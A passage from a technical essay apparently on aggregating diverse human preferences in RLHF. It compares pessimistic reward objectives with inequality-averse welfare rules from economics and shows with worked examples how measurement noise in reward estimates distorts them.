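The same caution applies to Mukherjee and colleagues' estimate of how much data a maximin method needs. In their theorem, the data needed to identify the worst-off group grows with the inverse fourth power of the entropy gap between groups when that gap is large, so a gap half as large requires about 16 times as much data. The result relies on the lemma, so it estimates how much data is needed to find the group with the highest entropy, which may not be the worst-off group.

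### Pessimism about each party's rewards

Zhong and colleagues deal with estimation error explicitly. For each party m (an individual or a group) they construct a confidence set, which contains the rewards that remain plausible given that party's comparisons. They then evaluate each policy using the least favorable rewards in these sets. Let V_m be the policy's value to party m under some plausible rewards. For M parties, the three pessimistic objectives are

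- Utilitarian: min over plausible rewards of (V₁ + … + V_M) / M
- Nash: min over plausible rewards of (V₁ × … × V_M)^(1/M)
- Egalitarian: min over plausible rewards of min over parties of V_m

Each party has its own confidence set, so every party m can be at its lowest plausible value, L_m, at the same time. The average and the geometric mean both fall when any positive value falls, so the utilitarian objective becomes the average of the L_m values and the Nash objective becomes their geometric mean.

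In the egalitarian case, the two minima merge into one. Fix a policy and list its value to every party under all of that party's plausible rewards. The egalitarian objective is the smallest number on the list. We can also find this number by taking the smallest value for each party, which is L_m, and then the smallest of these. Therefore

min over plausible rewards of min over parties of V_m = min(L₁, …, L_M).

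If party m's estimate is v and its margin of error is w, then its lower bound is L_m = v − w. Lowering the estimate by 0.1 has the same effect on the objective as widening the margin by 0.1, so a low L_m could reflect either disadvantage or poor measurement.

Suppose the current policy is worth 0.6 ± 0.1 to group A and 0.8 ± 0.5 to group B. The developers can raise the value for A or B by 0.15, but not both, and the margins would stay the same. Later they collect more labels from B, which reduce its margin to 0.1 without changing the estimate.

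| | B's margin is 0.5 | B's margin is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current lower bounds (A, B) | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Lower bounds if A improves | 0.65, 0.3 | 0.65, 0.7 |
| Lower bounds if B improves | 0.5, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.85 |
| Egalitarian choice | Improve B | Improve A |
| Nash choice | Improve B | Improve A |
| Utilitarian choice | Tie | Tie |

The egalitarian and Nash rules both favor B at first and A after the new labels arrive, although nobody's welfare has changed. B is no longer the lowest once its margin falls below 0.3. The utilitarian rule is indifferent both times because it counts a gain of 0.15 equally whoever receives it.

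If the margins are 95% intervals with independent normal errors, and the developers know nothing else about the groups, there is about a 22% chance that B is really worse off than A. After the new labels, the chance is about 0.3%. Someone who cares a great deal about the worst off might reasonably favor B because of a 22% chance. But the developers should then describe B as possibly worst off and consider whether collecting labels from B would do more good than changing the policy.

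The rule can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Suppose low-income students have rarely judged answers that mention the Pell Grant, so the estimated value of such an answer to them is 0.8 ± 0.5, while the estimate for a generic answer is 0.5 ± 0.1. If the lower bounds for high-income students are higher for both answers, the egalitarian rule chooses the generic answer, because its lower bound for low-income students is 0.4 rather than 0.3. Students who need the grant then don't hear about it because too few of them were asked to judge answers that mention it.

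Zhong and colleagues use lower bounds for a statistical reason. If the confidence sets contain the true rewards, the chosen policy's pessimistic score can't exceed its true welfare. Its loss compared with the best policy is then at most the gap between the best policy's true welfare and its pessimistic score. That gap is small if the comparisons cover the kinds of responses the best policy would give. The bound they prove on the loss shrinks at the same rate with more data under all three welfare rules, so a more egalitarian rule doesn't need a faster increase in data. The guarantee concerns true welfare under the chosen rule and doesn't mean that the party with the lowest bound is the worst off.

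Their simulation shows how errors from limited data differ from errors caused by ignoring disagreement. It has 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences, and half the parties supply twice as many comparisons as the others. Fitting a separate reward model to each party works better as the data grow, though never as well as the method with shared features. Fitting one reward model to everyone loses a lot of welfare at every sample size, even when each party has equal weight, because one model can't represent the preferences of all three clusters.

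Pessimism need not affect which group counts as worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, but for any given policy they subtract the same amount from every group's reward, so the order of the groups stays the same. In Zhong and colleagues' method, the penalty differs between parties, depending on how well each party's comparisons cover the policy's responses. A party may therefore gain by remaining hard to measure. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that their rule isn't strategyproof, so parties can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

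### Noisy groups and minimax regret

Researchers met a similar problem earlier in ordinary prediction tasks. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model to minimize its loss on whichever group has the highest average loss. But as Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, expected squared loss is the model's squared distance from the true average label plus the variance of the labels around that average, and no model can reduce that variance. If one group's labels vary much more than another's, that group can have the highest loss even when the model predicts its average labels accurately.

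*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two groups. Every label in the steady group is 0.1, while labels in the noisy group are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so they average 0.5. A model must predict every label in both groups with the same number, either 0.3 or 0.6. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that either prediction could give it.

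| | Predict 0.3 | Predict 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for the steady group | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss for the noisy group | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Highest loss | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Regret for the steady group | 0 | 0.21 |
| Regret for the noisy group | 0.03 | 0 |
| Highest regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Group DRO predicts 0.6, which reduces the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the steady group's by 0.21. Minimizing the highest regret gives a prediction of 0.3, because regret excludes the loss that neither prediction could avoid.

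The problem can be more extreme in linear regression. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one group is noisy enough, group DRO returns exactly the model that is best for that group. Minimax regret never does this unless all the groups have the same best model. When the groups' input data have the same covariance, the minimax regret solution is the center of the smallest ellipsoid that contains every group's best coefficients. The groups on its boundary share the largest regret.

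More data from a group reduces the errors in its estimated rewards but not the variance of its labels. A group DRO model can therefore keep favoring a noisy group however much data that group supplies, whereas in the example with groups A and B, B lost its priority with more labels.

Regret also helps with the arbitrary zero point of rewards, which can let one group's reward model dominate a maximin policy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, prevent this by subtracting

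β log E[e^(r/β)]

from each group's reward r, where the average E is over the starting model's responses. This quantity is the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that the group could get from a policy trained for it alone. Maximin on the adjusted rewards therefore amounts to minimizing the largest regret, with the KL penalty included. In the example with groups P and Q, the resulting policy chooses P's preferred response about 72% of the time, whatever constant we add to Q's rewards.

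Some earlier methods subtract each group's lowest reward instead. In the same example, Q's rewards would both be 0, P's would be 2 and 0, and the policy would stay at 50%. Subtracting a constant also doesn't correct the scale of a group's rewards. If labeling mistakes shrink a group's reward differences from 2 to 0.8, its apparent regret shrinks too. Regret based on Bradley-Terry rewards can therefore give noisy groups too little weight, whereas worst-case loss gives them too much.

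Minimax regret limits and tends to equalize how far each group falls short of its own best attainable result, which is different from protecting the worst off. Suppose one group gets 1.9 when the best it could get is 2, and another gets 8 when the best it could get is 10. Their regrets are 0.1 and 2, so minimax regret gives priority to the second group, even though it is already much better off. A group with no good options has little regret, so it gets little priority under this method.

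Agarwal and Zhang give a case where minimizing regret is arguably the wrong choice. They leave a small quantity unspecified, and setting it to 0.01 gives the following losses.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for group 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Loss for group 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Highest regret | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, under which group 1's loss is only 0.01 lower than under model 3 and group 2's is 0.5 higher. Group DRO selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider the better choice. Group 1's low loss under model 1 raises its regret under the other two models, even though neither rule would choose model 1.

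Comparing groups by regret doesn't solve the problem of poor measurement, because developers still have to estimate each group's best attainable result. Suppose two groups are indifferent among 1,000 responses, and the errors in their estimated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The best response will appear about 3.2 points above average for the poorly measured group and about 0.3 points above average for the other. A policy that picks responses at random would then seem to leave the poorly measured group with ten times as much regret, although both groups' true regret is zero.

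## Why do the two attitudes lead to the same formulas?

Economists have known about the overlap since 1970, when two articles in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* used the same mathematics. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, asked when one income distribution is more unequal than another, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz asked when one gamble is riskier than another. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, point out that the two articles use equivalent criteria if we ignore what the numbers stand for. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas about inequality in 1969, but Aaberge et al. (2017) report that Atkinson learned of them only after the journal had accepted his article.

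### One list of numbers, two meanings

Both articles evaluate a list of amounts by applying a concave function to each amount and averaging the results. Atkinson's amounts are the incomes of different people, while Rothschild and Stiglitz's are the possible outcomes of one gamble. If two lists have the same average, the following statements are equivalent:

- Everyone who uses a concave function likes the first list at least as much as the second.
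- Transfers from higher amounts to lower ones can turn the second list into the first.
- The second list has the same distribution as the first plus random noise that averages zero.

The third statement poses a problem for measuring inequality from reward estimates, because random errors spread the estimates out just as real inequality would.

The amounts 1, 4, 9 and 16 average 7.5. Their square roots average 2.5, and 2.5 squared is 6.25. If the amounts belong to four people, 6.25 is the equally distributed equivalent, meaning that 6.25 for everyone would be as good as the actual distribution. If they are four equally likely rewards for one response, 6.25 is the certainty equivalent, meaning that a sure reward of 6.25 would be as good as the uncertain one.

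The shortfall of 1.25 also has two meanings. For the four people, dividing it by the average gives Atkinson's index of inequality, about 17%. By this standard, society could lose about 17% of its total income and be no worse off if it shared the rest equally. For the gamble, 1.25 is the risk premium, the most that someone should give up to get the gamble's average for certain.

A more sharply curved function gives a lower value. The logarithm gives 4.90 and −1/x gives 2.81. All three functions belong to the family of power means that Zhong and colleagues apply to AI training. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) likens Atkinson's parameter for inequality aversion to economists' measure of relative risk aversion for gambles.

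### The exponential formula

The pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], comes from an imaginary contest. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. An adversary can replace p with any other distribution Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The adversary looks for the lowest total of

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p),

where E_Q[r] is the expected reward under Q. We can find the lowest total in four steps.

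1. Let C = E_p[e^(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C. Compared with p, Q* gives more probability to low rewards. Dividing by C makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. From the definition of KL divergence, KL(Q ‖ Q*) = KL(Q ‖ p) + E_Q[r]/β + log C.
3. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log C + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*).
4. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and the lowest total is −β log C.

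Suppose four ensemble members score a response at 1, 4, 9 and 16, and p gives each score a probability of 25%. With β = 5, the adversary changes these probabilities to about 56%, 30%, 11% and 3%. This lowers the expected reward from 7.5 to 3.23. Adding the adversary's penalty for changing the probabilities, 1.76, gives a pessimistic reward of 4.99.

| β | Adversary's weight on the lowest score | Pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
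|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 7.34 | 7.34 |
| 20 | 33% | 6.73 | 6.69 |
| 5 | 56% | 4.99 | 4.28 |
| 1 | 95% | 2.34 | −8.63 |
| 0.1 | about 100% | 1.14 | −153.75 |

A very large β penalizes changes to the weights so heavily that the adversary makes almost none, and the result approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, changes are barely penalized, so the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score and the result approaches the minimum, which is WCO.

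The last column is exact if the uncertain reward is normally distributed. With mean μ and variance σ², E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β), which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). The adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β, but the KL penalty adds back half of that.

For other distributions, subtracting the variance is only an approximation, and it fails badly when β is small. The five scores discussed earlier, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10, had a UWO value of 3.8 with λ = 0.5, and raising the 10 to 15 lowered it to −1.2. The exact formula with the matching β of 1 gives about 4.98 for both sets of scores. UWO leaves out the later terms of this formula, the first of which raises the value when the distribution has a long upper tail.

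The mathematics allows either optimism or pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β log E[e^(r/β)], which gives an uncertain response a value above its mean reward. They choose the pessimistic version because they want to stop policies from exploiting errors in the reward model.

### The same formula across people

Now let r₁ to r_n be the rewards of n people, and give each person a weight of 1/n. The formula becomes

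−β log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_n/β)) / n].

Welfare economists call this the Kolm-Pollak equally distributed equivalent. The four amounts 1, 4, 9 and 16 again give 4.99 when β is 5. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) includes Kolm's index of inequality, which is the mean minus the equally distributed equivalent, here 7.5 − 4.99 = 2.51. If the four amounts were ensemble scores, 2.51 would be the deduction for uncertainty.

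Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of options, so we can also rank them by the sum of −e^(−r/β) over people. This is a prioritarian sum with an exponential function as g. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent linear objective to decide where to put supermarkets. Its largest problem, for New York City, has over 200 million yes-or-no variables. The Kolm-Pollak formula allows a compromise between minimizing the average distance, which can leave a few residents very far from a store, and minimizing the longest distance, which doesn't take the other residents' distances into account.

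The formula has also reached RLHF as a rule about people. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines individual reward models with

(1/α) log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N].

Setting α = −1/β gives the formula above. The paper justifies the rule with principles from social choice theory, including symmetry between people and the Pigou-Dalton principle, rather than with errors in the reward model. It adds pessimism separately, by using the least favorable plausible rewards, as Zhong and colleagues do.

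An objective could instead use the exponential formula twice, once across people and once across hypotheses, with a different β for each. In the admissions assistant example, the 9s and 1s vary between students in answer A and between hypotheses in answer B, while the dull answer is worth 4 to everyone. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the three answers have the following values.

| Where the objective uses β = 5 | Answer A | Answer B | Dull answer |
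|---|---|---|---|
| Across people only | 3.55 | 5 | 4 |
| Across hypotheses only | 5 | 3.55 | 4 |
| Across both | 3.55 | 3.55 | 4 |

The first objective selects B, the second selects A, and the third selects the dull answer. When both uses have the same β, the two averages merge into a single average over all four cells of the value table. Swapping the rows and columns then doesn't change the result, so the objective treats inequality and uncertainty the same way.

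There is no obvious reason for the two values of β to match. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF for simplicity, but note that the two play different roles. This is a convenient default for pessimism, but we can't infer how much priority the worst-off student deserves from how closely a policy should stay to its starting model.

### From the average to the worst case

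Another pair of formulas uses a minimum instead of an exponential. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis for maxmin expected utility, a rule for people who can't settle on a single probability distribution. Such a person calculates an option's expected utility under each distribution in a set and judges the option by the lowest result. One of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, is that if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two should be at least as good as either, because the mixture can hedge against not knowing the probabilities.

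Suppose the four scores are again 1, 4, 9 and 16, and each could have a probability between 15% and 35%. The least favorable distribution gives 35% to each of the two lowest scores and 15% to each of the two highest, for an expected reward of 5.5. The rule gives the average, 7.5, if each probability has to be 25%, and the minimum, 1, if any probabilities are possible.

John Rawls's maximin criterion, from *A Theory of Justice*, is the extreme case applied to people instead of scores. The economist John Harsanyi defended the average instead, and both supported their rules with arguments about choice behind a veil of ignorance. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, argue that this framed the dispute too much as a choice between extremes. The maxmin formula with a set of weights, which they call "min-of-means", includes both positions and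 many between them.

In the example, weights between 15% and 35% would make a gain for either of the two worst-off people count more than twice as much as the same gain for either of the two best-off. That rule is fairly egalitarian, but it still counts gains to people other than the person with 1. A person behind the veil could likewise be cautious without planning only for the worst outcome. The formula doesn't determine how wide the set of weights should be, so Rawls and Harsanyi could still have disagreed about that.

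The Gini coefficient fits the same pattern. Gajdos and Weymark describe an equally distributed equivalent that weights amounts by rank. For four people, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, starting with the worst off, and the equivalent for the four amounts is 4.375. Decision theorists use the same calculation for gambles, but they weight ranked outcomes instead of ranked people.

The three families respond differently to changes in the reward scale.

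| Rule | Ranking survives adding one constant to all rewards | Ranking survives multiplying all rewards by one positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Power means | Not in general | Yes |
| Exponential formula with fixed β | Yes | Not in general |
| Minimum over a fixed set of weights | Yes | Yes |

*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) states that under the Kolm-Pollak formula, adding a constant to everyone's income adds the same constant to the equally distributed equivalent. This property matters because Bradley-Terry comparisons don't fix the zero point of the rewards. With β = 10, for example, rewards of 1 and 9 have a value of 4.22, so they rank above a reward of 4 for each person. Adding 10 to every reward preserves this ranking, but multiplying every reward by 3 reverses it, because the values become 9.06 and 12.

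As with maximin and WCO, none of these rules can generally cope with a constant added to just one person's or one model's rewards.

### Smooth ambiguity and the prioritarian sum

In the maxmin rule, a wide set of probabilities could mean that someone has little evidence or that they are very cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate these two possibilities. They value an option by

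E_μ[φ(E_π[u])].

Here π is one possible probability distribution over outcomes, and E_π[u] is the option's expected utility if π is correct. The function φ represents the person's attitude to ambiguity and is concave if they are ambiguity averse. The outer average weights the possible distributions by μ, the person's degrees of belief in them, which change with evidence.

In a version of Daniel Ellsberg's famous example, one of three events, A, B or C, will occur. The probability of A is known to be 1/3, but nobody knows how the remaining 2/3 divides between B and C. Many people would rather bet on A than on B, yet would rather bet on "B or C" than on "A or C". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that A is more likely than B and the second implies the reverse.

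Suppose someone thinks B's probability is equally likely to be 0 or 2/3. Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, and let φ be the square root function.

| Bet | Expected utility under each hypothesis | Average after taking square roots |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 |
| B | 0, 2/3 | 0.41 |
| B or C | 2/3, 2/3 | 0.82 |
| A or C | 1, 1/3 | 0.79 |

The model therefore predicts both choices. If we treat the two numbers in each row as the well-being of two people, the last column is a prioritarian sum divided by 2. A prioritarian who uses the square root would prefer giving 1/3 to each person over giving 0 to one and 2/3 to the other, because the arithmetic is the same. The concave function φ replaces the prioritarian function g, and the belief weights μ replace equal weights on people.

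The exponential formula is a special case here too. In an earlier version of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant ambiguity aversion corresponds to φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx). Averaging φ and converting the result back to the original scale gives Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic reward, with α = 1/β. As α grows without limit, the model approaches maxmin expected utility.

### Belief weights and weights on people

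The formulas match, but their weights mean different things. A weight on a hypothesis is a degree of belief, so it should change when evidence arrives. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study a case of the smooth model in which the person believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. With enough data, μ puts nearly all its weight on one hypothesis. The curvature of φ then makes almost no difference, because hardly any spread is left to penalize, but a prioritarian's g still matters after all the facts are known.

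Treating people as if they were hypotheses can make a minority disappear. Suppose ten students compare an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant with one that mentions it, and eight prefer the answer that leaves it out. Developers who attribute all disagreement to noise consider two hypotheses:

- Students prefer the answer without the grant, and each label shows this with a probability of 80%.
- Students prefer the answer with the grant, and each label favors the other answer with a probability of only 20%.

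If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, eight labels favoring the first and two favoring the second make the first 4,096 times as likely. If the answer without the grant is worth 9 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, its pessimistic reward with β = 5 is just under 9, because the second hypothesis has almost no weight left.

Neither hypothesis is true, because eight students value the answer at 9 and two value it at 1. The same formula with equal weights on the ten students gives 6.09. If the developers collected a thousand labels in the same proportions, the first figure would move even closer to 9, while the second would stay at 6.09.

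Evidence can still affect an inequality-averse objective. A better survey might correct the developers' estimate of what the answer is worth to a student, or show that low-income students make up 30% of users rather than 20%. In the second case, the group would get more weight because it contains more people, but each student would count as much as before. Horton and colleagues call this requirement symmetry, meaning that an inequality measure should stay the same if two people swap incomes. By contrast, if a hypothesis with 90% probability swaps rewards with one with 10% probability, the response's value should usually change.

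Equal weights can represent either beliefs or values. In their handbook chapter, Mongin and Pivato explain that Harsanyi's equal weights on people began as a claim about ignorance, in which an observer with no information about who they will be assigns every identity the same probability. Someone could keep the equal weights but defend them as an ethical commitment to equality. If the weights are beliefs, we can ask whether another observer could reasonably hold different ones. That question has much less force if the weights express the view that everyone matters equally.

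### One true hypothesis, many real people

Suppose four numbers, 1, 4, 9 and 16, describe a response. If they are the well-being of four people, someone really does have a well-being of 1. If they are the rewards the response would get under four hypotheses, at most one hypothesis is true, so the 1 may be a mistake that harms nobody.

The difference also affects how a bad outcome can be improved. Income can be transferred from the person with 16 to the person with 1, but developers can't transfer reward from a hypothesis that turns out to be false to the true one. They have to hedge by choosing a response that does reasonably well under both hypotheses, or gather evidence before choosing.

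Even so, the exponential formula can express pessimism when its weights are on people. Suppose the developers know that an answer is worth 9 to each high-income student and 1 to each low-income student, but aren't sure how many of each will use the assistant. Their best estimate is 80% and 20%. If they let the imaginary adversary change these shares subject to a KL penalty, with β = 5, they get 6.09, the same value that inequality aversion gives. Developers who care only about the average user could have this objective. If they learned that the shares really were 80% and 20%, they would have no reason for caution and would raise the answer's value to 7.4, while developers averse to inequality would leave it at 6.09.

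## What does a concave transform do to a noisy reward estimate?

Developers who want equality may apply a concave function to people's rewards. They don't know the true rewards, so they have to use estimates, and random error in the estimates lowers the result on average. An objective meant only to be fair between people can therefore become pessimistic about uncertain rewards.

### The second-order result

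Suppose a person's true reward is w and the estimate is w + e, where the error e averages zero and has variance s². If f is a smooth function and the errors are fairly small,

f(w + e) ≈ f(w) + f′(w) · e + f″(w) · e²/2.

Here f′ is the slope of f and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative for a concave function. When we average over the error, the middle term disappears because e averages zero, and e² becomes s²:

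average of f(w + e) ≈ f(w) + f″(w) · s²/2.

Let f be the square root, and suppose each estimate is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. For someone whose true reward is 4, the average square root is 1.996 instead of 2. For someone whose true reward is 1, it is 0.966 instead of 1. The same error lowers the average nearly nine times as much for the second person, because the square root bends more sharply at low values. The logarithm, the exponential function and most other functions that prioritarians use do too. A quadratic such as w − w²/40 bends equally everywhere, so the loss is the same for everyone.

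Dividing the loss by the slope expresses it in units of reward. For f(w) = −e^(−w/β), this gives s²/(2β) at every level of reward, which is the penalty UWO subtracts when λ = 1/(2β). A prioritarian who applies this function to noisy estimates is in effect subtracting UWO's penalty from each person's reward. The penalty still matters more for the badly off, because the function gives their rewards more weight. With β = 5, subtracting a small amount from a reward of 1 lowers the total about five times as much as subtracting the same amount from a reward of 9.

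### How noise can make the unequal response win

Two responses, X and Y, have the same total reward for two people, but Y shares it equally. The estimates for X are fairly precise, while one of the estimates for Y is not. The objective uses f(w) = −e^(−w), and the errors are normally distributed.

| | True rewards | Standard deviation of errors | Equally distributed equivalent without noise | With noise |
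|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 2, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| Response Y | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.2, 1.2 | 1.50 | 1.07 |

Normal noise with standard deviation s multiplies the average of e^(−w) by e^(s²/2), which is 1.02 when s is 0.2 and 2.05 when s is 1.2. For Y, e^(−1.5) is about 0.223 for each person, and the noise raises it to 0.228 for one and 0.458 for the other. The mean is 0.343, and −log(0.343) is 1.07. X now scores higher than Y, although X is the more unequal response and nobody gains from the change. The order reverses once the standard deviation of the noisy estimate passes about 0.7. The second-order formula is rough for an error as large as 1.2, and gives 1.19 for Y instead of 1.07.

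These figures are averages over the noise. If the developers estimated each reward once and compared the results, Y would still win slightly more than half the time. X wins on average because seriously underestimating the second person's reward brings a very large penalty, while an equally large overestimate brings only a small gain. The average is the relevant figure if training scores many responses of each kind, or if the objective averages f over several draws of the reward.

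An objective meant to favor equal outcomes can therefore make a policy avoid a response that serves a small group well, just because few people in the group have rated it. The egalitarian rule on lower bounds can have the same effect.

### When the deduction is correct

Developers should not always remove the deduction. Suppose the true rewards in a large population are normally distributed with variance 1, and the estimates add independent normal noise, also with variance 1. With the same f, the penalty for inequality (the average reward minus the equally distributed equivalent) is half the variance, so the true penalty is 0.5.

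The raw estimates have variance 2, which gives a penalty of 1.0. This is too high because it treats the noise as inequality.

The usual statistical remedy is to replace each estimate with a posterior mean, the best guess of the person's true reward given the estimate and the spread of rewards in the population. Here, half of the variance in the estimates is noise, so an estimate 2 points above average gives a posterior mean 1 point above average. Halving every estimate's distance from the average reduces the variance from 2 to 0.5, so the penalty becomes 0.25, which is too low.

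A third method is to average f over each person's posterior distribution, which covers the rewards the person might really have. Each posterior has variance 0.5, which adds another 0.25 to the penalty and brings it to the correct value of 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise.

| Variance of the noise | Raw estimates | Posterior means | Average of f over posteriors | True penalty |
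|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The extra 0.25 comes from Jensen's inequality. It reflects real differences between people, though it looks like a penalty for ignorance. Among people whose estimates are 2 points above average, true rewards have a variance of 0.5. The developers can calculate how much inequality the estimates leave out, even though they can't tell which of these people are worse off than estimated.

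In the example with X and Y, the true rewards were fixed and the errors scattered the estimates around them. Averaging f over those errors penalized inequality that didn't exist. In the population example, the estimates are fixed and the calculation averages f over the true rewards people might have. Both calculations average a concave function over a spread of values, so a developer who reads only the code could easily confuse them.

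The pooled reward model for the admissions assistant hides inequality much as posterior means do. Suppose it scores the answer that omits the Pell Grant at 7.4, the average of 9 for 80% of users and 1 for the rest. If we apply a concave function to that average and convert back, we get 7.4 again. If we instead average the exponential function over an unknown user's possible rewards and then convert back, we get 6.09, the same value as when we know which students are low-income.

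This works because the uncertainties about different users are independent. Suppose instead that everyone has the same reward, and the uncertainty about it has variance 1. Averaging f again deducts 0.5, although there is no inequality under any hypothesis. The deduction then reflects only pessimism, and whether an inequality-averse planner should make it depends on whether to average over hypotheses before or after comparing people.

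The method also depends on a correct assumption about how much people's true rewards vary. If the developers assumed a variance of 2 instead of 1, they would get a penalty of about 0.78. If they assumed 0.5, they would get about 0.28.

### How economists correct for measurement error

Economists face the same problem when they measure inequality from household surveys, because people misremember what they earned or spent. Chesher and Schluter (2002), in *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error*, derived approximate formulas for how far such errors distort various inequality and poverty measures. The distortion depends on the variance of the errors and the shape of the measured income distribution, but not on the shape of the error distribution. The second-order result likewise depends on the errors only through s².

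This makes correction practical, because researchers can estimate the relevant features of the income distribution from the survey itself and need only one other number, the error variance. They can use an estimate of that variance to calculate a corrected measure, or try several values and see how much the result changes if they don't have one. Chesher and Schluter demonstrate the method on Indonesian household expenditure data.

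*A Quick and Dirty Estimate of Measurement Error in Household Survey Consumption* (Pritchett, Sumarto and Suryahadi, 2000), another study of Indonesian data, estimates that measurement error makes up less than 20% of the total variance in household expenditure. If the share were 20%, the true variance would be 80% of the measured variance, and an inequality measure proportional to the variance would be 25% too high before correction.

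D'Alessio's *Measurement Errors in Survey Data and the Estimation of Poverty and Inequality* summarizes Chesher and Schluter's finding that errors independent of true income tend to raise the Gini coefficient. These errors also raise the share of people counted as poor if the poverty line is below the most common income. More people are then just above the line than just below it, so random errors move more people below the line than above it. A developer who counts how many users a policy serves badly could overestimate the number for the same reason.

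D'Alessio estimated how large the errors were by comparing repeated measurements of the same Tanzanian households. On a scale where 1 means no error, the reliability of total spending was about 0.73 for a one-week diary and about 0.9 for a four-week diary. A household that buys a large sack of rice every other week looks rich one week and poor the next, so a one-week survey exaggerates inequality even if every entry is accurate. Similarly, someone who has rated only a few of the assistant's answers might appear unusually well or badly served because of which answers they happened to see.

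D'Alessio also describes a correction called simulation-extrapolation. Researchers add more random error to the data, recalculate the inequality index at several levels of added error, and extend the trend back to zero error. In the population example, the raw estimates gave a penalty of 1.0, which rises to 1.5 with added noise of variance 1 and to 2.0 with added noise of variance 2. These three points lie on a straight line, and extending it back by the original noise variance of 1 gives the true penalty of 0.5. For most indices the trend is curved, so the extrapolation is less exact.

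Errors don't always exaggerate inequality. In the lecture *Measurement error*, Jenkins (2021) considers mean-reverting errors, which tend to make low incomes too high in the data and high incomes too low. If this tendency is strong enough, measured inequality is lower than true inequality. For the variance of log income, this happens when the covariance between true income and the error is negative and its absolute value is more than half the variance of the error.

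It can be hard to tell which kind of error a dataset contains. Jenkins and Fernando Rios-Avila compared survey reports of earnings with tax records for 5,971 people in the UK. If the tax records are correct, the survey errors are mean-reverting. But the mean reversion disappeared when they fitted a model that allows for errors in both sources. In that model, the survey overstates inequality. The standard deviation of log earnings was 0.81 in the survey, compared with an estimated true value of 0.73.

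Posterior means have mean-reverting errors by construction. In the population example, their errors have variance 0.5 and a covariance of −0.5 with the true rewards. This is well past the point where errors start to reduce the measured inequality, so the posterior means understated it. Regularization has a similar effect on a reward model when it pulls the estimates for groups with little data towards a common value. So a developer who finds little inequality between groups in the learned rewards can't assume that the true inequality is just as small.

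### Too few draws

Averaging a concave function over possible rewards also requires enough draws to represent them. For the exponential formula, Hahami and colleagues point out that an estimate from a finite ensemble is too high on average, so the objective is less pessimistic than its designers intended. The bias grows with the spread of the rewards relative to β. With a single draw, the formula returns that draw with no deduction.

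Rare bad outcomes cause the largest errors. Suppose a response has a 90% chance of being worth 5 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, and β is 1. The mean is 4, and the pessimistic reward is −2.70. If developers draw five independent reward hypotheses from this distribution, there is a 59% chance that all five put the reward at 5, in which case the formula gives 5. The average result over all possible ensembles is 1.50, more than 4 points above the correct value of −2.70.

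Hahami and colleagues recommend UWO with λ = 1/(2β) as the default for small ensembles. If the variance estimate divides by K − 1 rather than K, where K is the number of members, this rule has no bias when rewards are normally distributed. The rewards in the example are not normally distributed, and the rule gives −0.5 on average, which is closer to −2.70 but still too high.

*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) studies the same formula applied to losses and finds that the estimate can be substantially too optimistic even with many samples, especially for very risk-averse decision makers. One way to correct the estimate is to fit a distribution to the data, simulate new samples from it and measure the bias in those. This correction didn't work well enough with an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. The paper's better methods focus on fitting the tail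 of the distribution, where the rare large losses are.

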